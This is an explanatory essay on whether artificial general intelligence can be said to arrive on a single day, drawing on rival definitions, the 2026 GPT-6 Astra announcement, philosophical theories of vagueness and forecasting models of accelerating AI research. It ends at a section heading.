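# Can AGI Be Declared Reached on a Single Day?

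## What people mean by reaching AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A chess program, by contrast, can beat every human at one game but do nothing else. The largest AI companies aim to build AGI, and in September 2026 some of the industry's leaders began to say that it exists. But definitions differ over which tasks count, which people the machine has to match and how wide the range must be, so the same AI system can be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

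### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how future technologies might set off arms races. He meant machines at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They had to be able to replace human brains in jobs ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

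Hardly anyone noticed, and a few years later another group came up with the same term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked that it recalled the "g factor", the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also thinks the word "general" is problematic, because no real intelligence is completely general.

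In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term "AGI" caught on partly as a complaint. Deep Blue, a computer built for chess, had beaten the champion Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that their colleagues were perfecting machines for single tasks and forgetting the field's original aim. These researchers used the term to name a direction for their work, so they didn't need to define the point at which AGI would be reached.

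People want a date now because they have attached consequences to it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promises in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Holding the company to that promise would require knowing what success is and roughly when to expect it. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues more broadly in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever fixes the definition also fixes the moment when people can say "we have arrived", and that this moment can move company valuations and set off regulation. Fiction may also make people want a date. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* went into operation on January 12, 1992, and that Skynet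 in the *Terminator* films became a new order of intelligence on August 29, 1997.

### Four families of definition

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what would count as achieving it, and concludes that the best-known ones measure different quantities. Four families of definitions matter most to whether AGI can be declared reached on a single day.

One family of definitions uses the human mind as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts an AI as AGI when it matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and breaks that versatility down into many tasks, each testing a particular mental ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from what psychology and neuroscience have learned about people. It acknowledges that some parts of human thinking may not matter in a machine, and that machines may well have processes that people lack. A checklist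 drawn from people could therefore exclude a system that gets the same results in a different way.

Another group of definitions is based on work. The best-known one, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two conditions in that phrase. The system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every action. A model that drafts excellent reports but needs someone to guide each step would not meet the second condition. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed a similar "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

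OpenAI has not kept to one wording. *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (The Next Web, 2018), an article on OpenAI's new charter, summed up the company's aim as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI later used almost the same phrase in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work or autonomy. A system could be smarter than most people and still be unable to hold down a job. When OpenAI's chief executive restated its mission in April 2026, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), AGI was still the goal, but the text did not define it.

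François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, rejects both approaches. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a performance test, but Chollet would call the faster learner far more intelligent. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, he has little interest in machines that do ordinary tasks, because he thinks memorisation can be enough for those tasks. He designs his puzzles to be easy for people and absent from models' training data.

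Other definitions are based on AI's effect on the world rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed a good deal of charitable money towards AI risk, wrote in 2016 of "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately included systems that transform society but lack many human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Strictly, transformative AI is a separate concept from AGI, though related, and that review treats it as such. But many people who ask when AGI will come are asking about an upheaval of this kind, and a definition that left it out would not address their question.

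### What the definitions leave open

Each of these phrases is less precise than it looks. Anyone applying OpenAI's eleven-word charter definition, for example, has to choose how to interpret almost every word.

"Humans" could mean the average adult or the best specialist. An AI may well draft a contract better than most people years before it can do so better than a contract lawyer. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly compares AI with a well-educated individual, not with the combined knowledge of all such individuals. Surveys of experts have often used another standard, under which AI must carry out most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". The charter doesn't specify which humans it means, although a comparison based on paid work presumably means the people who do that work for a living.

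"Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly everything. Aguilera Briones cites a threshold common among forecasters, the automation of more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025. The threshold specifies a year because jobs change as machines take over parts of them, so without a fixed baseline the roles being counted would keep changing. The meaning of "most" also depends on what is counted, since half of all tasks, half of all jobs and half of all wages are different amounts of work.

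Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that AGI arrives when a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Such tasks proved hard for robots, an example of what researchers call Moravec's paradox, that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. As the difficulty became clear, Mitchell told Scientific American, common definitions lost their connection to the physical world, until AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately excludes motor skills. The charter does not, and much economically valuable work involves lifting, driving or repairing things. A reader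 who includes that work will date AGI later than one who does not, perhaps by many years.

"Systems" is plural, and it matters whether one machine must do everything. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example. Within days of releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The stronger model's work can count towards an assessment of OpenAI's technology as a whole, but it is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

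Finally, "outperform" could refer to what a machine can do or to what it does in actual workplaces. The 90 percent threshold counts jobs that AI could feasibly do, whether or not any employer has adopted it. Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone can determine whether AI could do a job without deploying it, and that seems right for jobs that consist largely of dealing with surprises. Transformative AI, by contrast, requires use, since a machine that nobody uses cannot transform an economy. New technologies usually take years to spread through offices and factories, a process economists call diffusion, so a definition that requires use will be met later than one that requires only ability.

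The same word leaves the required reliability unstated. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the new model, GPT-6 can complete tasks about 12 hours long on its own with a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes long with an 80% success rate. Few employers would keep a person who failed half their assignments, yet none of the four families includes a success rate in its headline wording.

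### Why the choices matter: jagged capabilities

If they improved evenly, machines would pass the average person and the expert and meet the reliability standard in quick succession, so the choice of definition would not affect the date much.

AI systems have improved very unevenly. They exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged capabilities. By September 2026 AI could write advanced mathematical proofs that a computer can check. That same month Huxiu described a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without judgement and lost $62,000 in the first four months. A person who could write the proofs could almost certainly manage to pay the rent. Such abilities tend to go together in people, which is why employers can use an exam or a job interview to help predict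 how a candidate will do on other tasks. That inference is much weaker for AI, so AI can meet a definition of AGI that rests mainly on proofs well before it meets one that includes running a shop.

Musser describes the related mistake of confusing how general a system is with how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly. AGI requires both generality and skill, and definitions differ on how much of each.

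### Ability, demonstration and announcement

Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI, the date it was reached could mark when a system gained the ability, when someone demonstrated it, or when someone announced it. The release of Astra shows how far apart in time these events can be.

An AI system gains its abilities before they are announced, usually in private. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing, so the model presumably had most of its release-day abilities some time earlier. A definition's crossing date is the first day on which some AI system meets that definition. It may pass without anyone outside the company knowing, or without anyone knowing at all.

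A demonstration needs a test, and the result depends on how the testers set it up. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, tested Astra in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard stresses that the model was identical in both runs. An observer who had only the standard result would have missed an ability the model already had. ARC Prize does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI.

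People can announce AGI at any time, including before the ability exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for Astra on September 3, 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He believed that the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and the launch materials made no formal claim. When reporters asked whether this was an official declaration, he answered that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had named a definition or a test.

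Brockman was even vaguer about the timing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought most people's threshold for AGI would fall around the previous model, Astra or the next one. So even Brockman, who made the announcement on September 3, did not present that as the date AGI was reached.

If reasonable definitions of AGI are met months or years apart, it will be hard to say whether AGI was reached on any single day. Historians will have less trouble recording who announced it and when.

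## The view that there is no single day

One answer is that no such day can exist, because "AGI" is a name for several achievements and AI will reach them at different times. The argument has four steps:

1. Several definitions of AGI are reasonable. Informed people use each of them, and nothing in the history of the term makes one correct and the others mistaken.
2. Each reasonable definition has its own crossing date.
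3. AI improves unevenly, so the crossing dates lie well apart.
4. No single day is therefore the crossing date for all the reasonable definitions. Anyone who names one day as the arrival of AGI has chosen a definition, knowingly or not.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. A critic might argue that one definition is better than its rivals, or that people could agree to use a single test. A critic might also doubt that the dates are far apart. If AI met every reasonable definition within the same week, there would still be no single day, but few people would mind, since historians could name the week. How much the argument matters therefore depends on the spread, which is the time between AI meeting the first reasonable definition and meeting the last.

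### Why the differences once mattered little

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why few people worried about any of this while AGI was far away. It used to seem possible that AI would climb a single ladder, from the mind of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, or from preschooler to high-school student to PhD graduate. In that case, a machine that matched most people at most tasks would be only slightly less capable than one that beat experts at nearly all of them. AI would have met the rival definitions at roughly the same time, so nobody needed to choose between them.

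The term "AGI" worked well enough when people only needed it to name a direction. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that looks like a single object from a distance but is many scattered points up close. She thinks the best AI systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions of AGI while falling well short of others'.

As evidence, Toner points out that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still thought it was a decade or more away. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who share a definition can also disagree about how capable the machines are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, the same organisations and the same data often disagree widely about timelines. But she also gives an example in which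 the definitions themselves differ. One speaker uses "AGI" for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, equipped with tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. These three could agree on every fact about existing systems and still give dates decades apart.

Toner would rather people stopped using the term "AGI" and named the milestone they mean, such as AI that does all AI research, or AI that can keep itself supplied with energy and chips without human help. She still finds "superintelligence" useful because today's AI is far from it. By her own reasoning, that term should also become less clear as AI gets closer.

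Altman had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2024, in a session transcribed by the podcast Latent Space, the company's product chief, Kevin Weil, recalled that people used to think of AGI as binary, so that they would go to sleep one night without it and wake up the next day with it. Altman agreed that this no longer seemed right. He expected a blurry period on a smooth exponential curve, and he thought most people "looking back at history" would not agree on when AI had hit the milestone. He compared this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He had always considered the test a very clear milestone, but AI went through a fuzzy period in reaching it and then, as he remembered it, no one cared. Windows Central reported that on a later podcast he similarly said AGI "kinda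 went whooshing by".

Altman has a stake in this question because his company has made promises that depend on when AGI arrives, but his argument can be judged without trusting him. If AI capabilities improve smoothly, no single point marks the arrival of AGI, and anyone who wants a date has to choose a threshold.

### Two different faults in the word

Toner thinks smooth progress would have brought the definitions together, whereas Altman thinks it makes the date impossible to find. Both can be right, because they have noticed different faults in the word "AGI". Toner is mainly describing ambiguity, which is when a word has several distinct meanings. Altman is describing vagueness, which is when a single meaning has borderline cases and no exact point at which it starts to apply.

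The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word "child" to distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, in which case a sixty-year-old is still her mother's child, or it can mean a young person. A speaker can clear up that ambiguity by saying which she meant. But if she meant a young person, there are still borderline cases, and she can't remove those by explaining what she meant. She may decide to count everyone under eighteen as a child, and a law may require her to, but that is a new rule for a special purpose, because the ordinary meaning of "child" doesn't set an exact age at which childhood ends.

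Even if everyone agreed tomorrow to use the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems, AI would come to meet it over a stretch of time rather than on an exact day. Agreement would remove the ambiguity about what "AGI" means, but "highly autonomous" would still be vague. An AI that asks its supervisor a question every ten minutes is not highly autonomous and one that asks every ten years is, but no particular interval between them marks the change.

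Suppose a committee removed the vagueness but not the ambiguity, by writing an exact list of tasks, a pass mark and a required success rate for each family of definitions. Each definition would then have a precise crossing date, but there would still be several definitions, and the committee would have given no reason to prefer one to another. To give AGI an exact date, people have to pick one meaning and also draw a line through its borderline cases.

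More testing can settle some borderline cases. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, and if she is still in doubt, she consults a weight-for-height chart. Her uncertainty is relative to her method. A case is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle it. Public arguments about whether a new model is AGI tend to mix the two kinds of case. Testers can find out whether the model can finish a week-long project unaided, but there may be no answer to whether finishing most such projects, but not all, makes it "highly autonomous".

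Someone can still decide such a case. Philosophers judge the decision by whether it is simple and useful and leaves most of the clear cases classified as before, rather than by whether it is true, since by assumption no fact settles the case. If an organisation announces an exact threshold for AGI, that threshold can likewise be a good one even though the organisation chose it rather than discovered it.

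### A heap of days

Vagueness also supports an argument that AGI can never arrive at all. This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain cannot make the difference, so two grains do not make a heap, and neither do three. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists what the argument requires: a series ordered by whatever determines whether the word applies, very small differences between neighbours, and a word that clearly applies at one end of the series and clearly does not at the other.

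Days can take the place of grains:

- The best AI system on January 1, 2010 was not AGI.
- If the best AI system on one day was not AGI, then the best system on the following day was not AGI either, because a day's progress is too small to matter.
- Therefore no AI system will ever be AGI.

The argument works equally well in reverse. If we start from a future machine that everyone accepts as AGI and take away one day of progress at a time, the same reasoning implies that the best AI of 2010 was also AGI.

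AI improves in small steps during training, even though companies release models every few months and the best public system can get much better overnight. A company trains a model over weeks or months and saves many versions along the way, most of them slightly better than the one before. A release would settle the date only if it skipped the whole borderline zone, going from a model that no reasonable person calls AGI to one that everybody does. Brockman guessed that most people's thresholds would fall around one of three successive OpenAI models, which suggests that no single release has been a big enough jump.

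Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the sorites argument contains a mistake. The obvious candidate is the premise that one small step never matters. But in ordinary logic, denying that premise means accepting that some small step does matter. There was then a last day without AGI, followed immediately by a first day with it, which is the single day whose existence was in doubt. Theories of vagueness disagree about how to interpret this sharp step, and therefore about what a date for AGI could be.

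### True, false and unsettled

According to one popular theory, supervaluationism, a vague word can be made exact in many acceptable ways, called precisifications. "Heap" could start at 50 grains or at 51, for example, but it could not sensibly start at one. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false.

In the case of AGI, each reasonable definition, made exact, is a precisification. The sentence "AGI has been reached" is false until AI meets the first definition, true from the day it meets the last, and unsettled in between. The unsettled period lasts exactly as long as the spread between the earliest and latest crossing dates. If those dates were in 2025 and 2033, then for eight years neither "we have AGI" nor "we don't have AGI" would be true.

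For supervaluationists, the sentence "AGI has a first day" is true because AGI has a first day on each precisification. But as long as the definitions have different crossing dates, no date is the first day on all of them, so no sentence that names a particular date as AGI's first day is true. For example, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era on September 3, 2026, but "AGI's first day was September 3, 2026" is not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the same result for heaps. Supervaluationists accept that the line between heaps and non-heaps falls somewhere, but deny that anyone could truthfully name the number of grains at which it falls.

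Many people find this hard to accept, since it is odd for "some day was the first" to be true when no particular day can truthfully be called the first. Some supervaluationists reply that vagueness comes from our language, where we have left certain choices unmade, and that there is no mysterious gap in the world itself. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe concedes that the result is counterintuitive but thinks supervaluationism still does better overall than its competitors.

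The theory has a more practical weakness when applied to AGI. "AGI has been reached" becomes true only when AI meets the most demanding reasonable definition, so the answer depends on which definitions count as reasonable. Toner's collection includes a definition from Pennachin and Goertzel's book that requires a program to have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". If that definition counts, AGI might remain unsettled forever, because nobody knows how to establish that a program has worries. Excluding it would require a justification. "Reasonable" is also vague, so the unsettled period for AGI would itself have no exact beginning or end. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness and often illustrate it with twilight, since there is no exact moment when day ends or when twilight begins.

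Philosophers also designed supervaluation for vague words, whereas a list of rival definitions is closer to ambiguity. If a friend says she is going to the bank, people work out whether she means a riverbank or a financial bank. They don't treat her sentence as unsettled until she has visited both. Similarly, a researcher who has one exact definition of AGI in mind makes a claim that is true or false by that definition. Supervaluation fits better when the speaker has never chosen a definition, which is common. Toner finds that when people have to define AGI clearly, their answers tend to differ a lot in the details, even if they sound alike.

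Other philosophers allow truth to come in degrees. On their view, "he is bald" can be truer of one man than of another who is less bald. "AGI has been reached" might then have been slightly true in 2022 and mostly true some years later, and a curve showing how true it was over time would replace the date. This suits Altman's picture of a smooth exponential much better than it suits jagged capabilities. The encyclopedia entry points out that if two reddish patches differ in hue and in brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. AI systems differ in many more respects than colours do. One system might prove harder theorems than another but be worse at running a shop, and it isn't clear that either must be closer to AGI.

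### A boundary that nobody can find

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that we cannot discover where they lie. On this view, there is an exact minimum number of grains that makes a heap. The position is called epistemicism because it treats vagueness as a lack of knowledge. Its appeal is that it preserves ordinary logic. Every sentence is still true or false, and the sorites argument fails because one of its small steps crosses the boundary.

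Williamson argues that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, or are disposed to use it, across an enormous number of situations, and that all of this usage together fixes a sharp boundary. Nobody can work out where that boundary is, because nobody can survey all the usage and nobody knows how it determines the boundary.

He adds a principle about inexact knowledge. To know that something is blue, rather than merely guess correctly, a person must see a shade far enough from the boundary that a slightly different shade would also be blue. Otherwise she could easily have been wrong. Likewise, a person can know that the AI of a given day is AGI only if the almost identical AI of the day before was AGI too. On the first day of AGI, the previous day's AI was not AGI, so nobody can know that day that AGI has arrived. They can know it only later, once AI is safely past the boundary, and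 by then there is no way to identify the day it crossed.

Epistemicism therefore implies that AGI arrived on a particular day, but that nobody can find out which. A forecaster could bet on the right date if epistemicism is true, but not if supervaluationism is, because then no date is right. The difference hardly matters to a historian writing in 2050, who could not name the day in either case. It does matter to anyone who thinks that "AGI must have arrived on some day" is enough to show that further investigation could find that day.

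Williamson's view gives limited support to the idea of a single day, because each sharp boundary belongs to one meaning of a word. If "AGI" has four meanings, there are four hidden days, and his view does not bring them closer together. It also implies that a word's boundary can move as people's use of the word changes, and use of "AGI" has been changing quite rapidly. Delia Graff Fara developed a version in which the boundary moves with the speaker's interests, so that it never falls at the point the speaker is currently considering. On her view, an investor and a safety researcher could both use "AGI" correctly while drawing different lines.

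Even supporters of epistemicism grant that it is hard to believe. Critics add that it replaces one mystery with others, because no one can ever know the full pattern of usage or the rule that turns usage into a boundary. Most theorists of vagueness prefer to attribute it to what words mean. Epistemicism is also harder to accept for "AGI" than for a word like "tall", which millions of people have used steadily for centuries, enough to fix its boundary if anything can. People have used "AGI" for only about two decades, and many of them disagree about what it means.

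### If AI speeds up AI research

All of this would matter much less if AI met the different definitions of AGI at nearly the same time, and there is a serious case that it will. AI companies use AI to do AI research. As the systems get better at research, they help produce better systems, which do more of the work. If that loop becomes strong enough, years of progress could fit into months. AI would then meet one definition after another before people could settle which one counted. The differences that Toner describes would still exist, but too briefly to matter.

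In 2024, Altman said that AGI would have no clear date, but that an AI materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research would feel to him like "some sort of important discontinuity". He then said that even this was probably just another part of the smooth curve.

A hypothetical example shows how much acceleration could reduce the spread. Suppose there are three reasonable definitions of AGI, and that at the current pace AI would meet them in 2025, 2028 and 2033, a spread of eight years. Now suppose that from the start of 2027, AI research makes progress four times faster. The 2028 definition was one year away, so AI now meets it in a quarter of a year, at 2027.25. The 2033 definition was six years away, so AI now meets it in one and a half years, at 2028.5. The 2025 date doesn't change, because it has already passed. The new spread is 3.5 years.

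In general, if progress becomes *k* times faster from a time *s*, any crossing date *t* that is later than *s* moves to *s* + (*t* − *s*)/*k*. Dates earlier than *s* don't move. With the same three invented dates, different assumptions give these results:

| Invented case | Easiest definition | Middle definition | Hardest definition | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | 8 years |
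| Four times faster from 2027 | 2025 | 2027.25 | 2028.5 | 3.5 years |
| Infinitely fast from 2027 | 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | 2 years |
| Four times faster from 2024 | 2024.25 | 2025 | 2026.25 | 2 years |

In this example, no acceleration from 2027, however extreme, can bring the spread below two years, because AI had met the easiest definition two years earlier. A fourfold speed-up shrinks the whole spread to a quarter only if it begins before AI has met any of the definitions. If it begins later, it can only bring forward the remaining dates. If Toner is right that AI has already passed some people's definitions, the acceleration is too late to make all the dates coincide.

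### What the models of acceleration predict

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known case for very fast acceleration. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligent, all during 2027. If something like that happened, historians could easily name the year, but the milestones would still be several months apart.

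Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since compared the scenario with events and estimates that actual progress has been roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast. The group now forecasts with a mathematical model whose first main milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, which the group treats as AGI, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast time between these milestones is one estimate of how far apart a fairly narrow achievement and a very broad one would be as progress accelerates.

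In January 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave the start of 2035 as his median date for AI that matches top experts. His median for the Automated Coder was then early 2032, about three years earlier, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). A few months later he moved the Automated Coder to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that shift by more than a year in one quarter are too imprecise to show whether the gap is two years or four, but they show that someone who takes the acceleration seriously enough to model it can still expect years between milestones.

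The group's later update in 2026 explains the simplest form of the Automated Coder forecast. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder at a twentyfold speed-up, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That is a little more than four doublings, which takes about 21 months. The starting point is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's speed-up, while a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of four.

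That update also slowed the model's later stages. The forecasters had previously assumed that each software improvement took effect at once. In reality a company must first train a new model, and adding this training time made very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, then adjusted the results by hand. In a quarter of his simulated futures, he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. In some of the others, he capped the gap at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI that also speeds up chip design. Halstead presents these numbers as judgements. All the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

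Thomas Kwa built a simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa was worried that the AI Futures model depended too heavily on a few of its 33 parameters. Changing just one, which describes whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and leaves that one out.

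Kwa assumes that people must still do whatever research AI cannot do, and that this part limits the overall pace. If AI handles a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), by Amdahl's law. Automating half the work makes people twice as productive, automating 90 percent makes them ten times as productive, and automating 99 percent makes them a hundred times as productive. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when AI is already doing nearly all of the research. By then, AI has probably met several definitions of AGI, and the acceleration can't bring those dates any closer to the rest.

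Kwa guesses that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026, and his median date for more than 99 percent is late 2032. His model therefore puts nearly seven years between these two levels of automation in a single kind of work, even with the feedback loop included. People who define AGI by the automation of research, but disagree about whether "most" of it is enough, could give dates several years apart. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions, and he notes that progress could be faster if AI came to have much better judgement than people about which research to pursue. He also expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone intentionally slows it.

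The results of Tom Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, are closer to the objection. They suggest that AI may take a few years, rather than decades, to go from barely speeding up research to being able to fully replace researchers. But in many versions of the model, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI substantially transforms the world before it fully matches people. AI could then meet a definition based on its effects before one based on human-level ability, so acceleration may change the order of the dates as well as the time between them.

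### What acceleration does not speed up

These models mostly concern research done on computers. The definitions cover more than that, and three kinds of work could delay some of the dates.

The need to run experiments limits how fast AI research can go. Researchers have to try their ideas by training and testing models, which uses chips, and adding a million AI researchers does not add any chips. Kwa's model accounts for this by assuming that research output grows much more slowly than the labour that goes into it. His ranges imply that a hundredfold increase in labour, with the same computing power, would multiply output by only about 1.6 to 5. Automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would therefore speed up research by something like the fourfold factor in the invented example. Total output in his model eventually rises far more than that, because computing power is growing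 too. Some experts argue that shortages of hardware, data or new theoretical ideas could leave a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and real superintelligence. Their critics reply that very capable systems would find ways around such shortages.

A definition that includes all economically valuable work takes even longer to meet, because it requires machines that can repair a roof or care for a patient. Better AI could design better robots quickly, but someone still has to build the factories, make the parts and find out what breaks. Suppose that in the invented example the hardest definition includes physical work, and that three of its remaining six years are building and testing that AI can't speed up. AI shortens the other three years to nine months. It then meets the definition at 2030.75 rather than 2028.5, and the spread is 5.75 years. The size of this delay is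 disputed. Lifland expects faster progress than his group's model predicts, partly because AI would also automate the production of hardware and eventually the wider economy.

Diffusion matters most for definitions that require AI to change the world. It took two to four decades after American factories began to adopt electric power for productivity to rise across manufacturing. Some people, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread slowly too, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses and people may resist. But AI could spread faster than electric power did, because software needs no new wiring and a sufficiently capable AI might plan and manage its own introduction into a business. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than redesigning a hospital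 around one, so the early user numbers are weak evidence of how long the deeper changes will take.

The economics of adoption makes it unlikely that the use of AI would keep up with its ability. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) separates the share of work that AI could do, which rises with its capability, from the share it actually does, which moves gradually towards that ceiling as costs fall and companies adjust. The date when AI can do nearly all work is therefore different from the date when it does. Song's larger conclusions about profit depend on a strict theory in which only human labour creates value, but this part of the model does not. In another invented case, if AI became able to do all work overnight, and each year employers handed over a fifth of the work that people were still doing, AI would take a little more than ten years to reach 90 percent of the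 work.

So acceleration could push some dates further apart. If AI research speeds up fourfold from 2027 but adoption doesn't speed up, the middle definition in the invented example moves from 2028 to 2027.25, while a definition based on economic change stays at 2033, and the gap between them grows from 5 years to 5.75. Dates are most likely to converge for people who define AGI purely by what AI can do at a computer and who set the bar high enough that no system had cleared it before the acceleration began. Their dates might fall within a single year, and they could reasonably speak of the year of AGI.

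## The view that a chosen test can supply a date

People can date AGI to a single day by choosing a test in advance. They list the tasks, pass marks and conditions, and agree to count AGI as reached when an AI system first passes. This choice is called a stipulation. People who favour it can accept that no single day suits every reasonable definition, and they think it is sensible to respond by picking one definition and keeping to it.

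### Lines through a continuum

Scientists and lawmakers often draw such lines. The atmosphere thins gradually and has no top edge, yet people want to know who has been to space. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which keeps aviation records, puts the boundary at 100 kilometres. The US Air Force gave astronaut wings to pilots who flew above 50 miles, or about 80 kilometres. The X-15 rocket plane first passed 50 miles in July 1962 and 100 kilometres in July 1963. A historian can give either date for when it first reached space without confusing anybody, as long as she says which line she means.

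Naming a test in advance also makes a claim of AGI checkable, because sceptics can run the test themselves. Jensen Huang named no test when he announced that AGI had been reached, so nobody could point to a result that would have proved him wrong.

Aguilera Briones grounds this approach in Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication. Carnap recommended replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one made for a purpose. For AGI, this means asking what people need the concept for, rather than what "AGI" really means. A regulator may need a concept that different people will apply with the same result, even if it captures less of what people mean by intelligence.

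To set the edge of space, people only had to choose a number, because height is a single quantity. For AGI, they also have to choose what to measure and how to combine the results.

### Ten domains and one score

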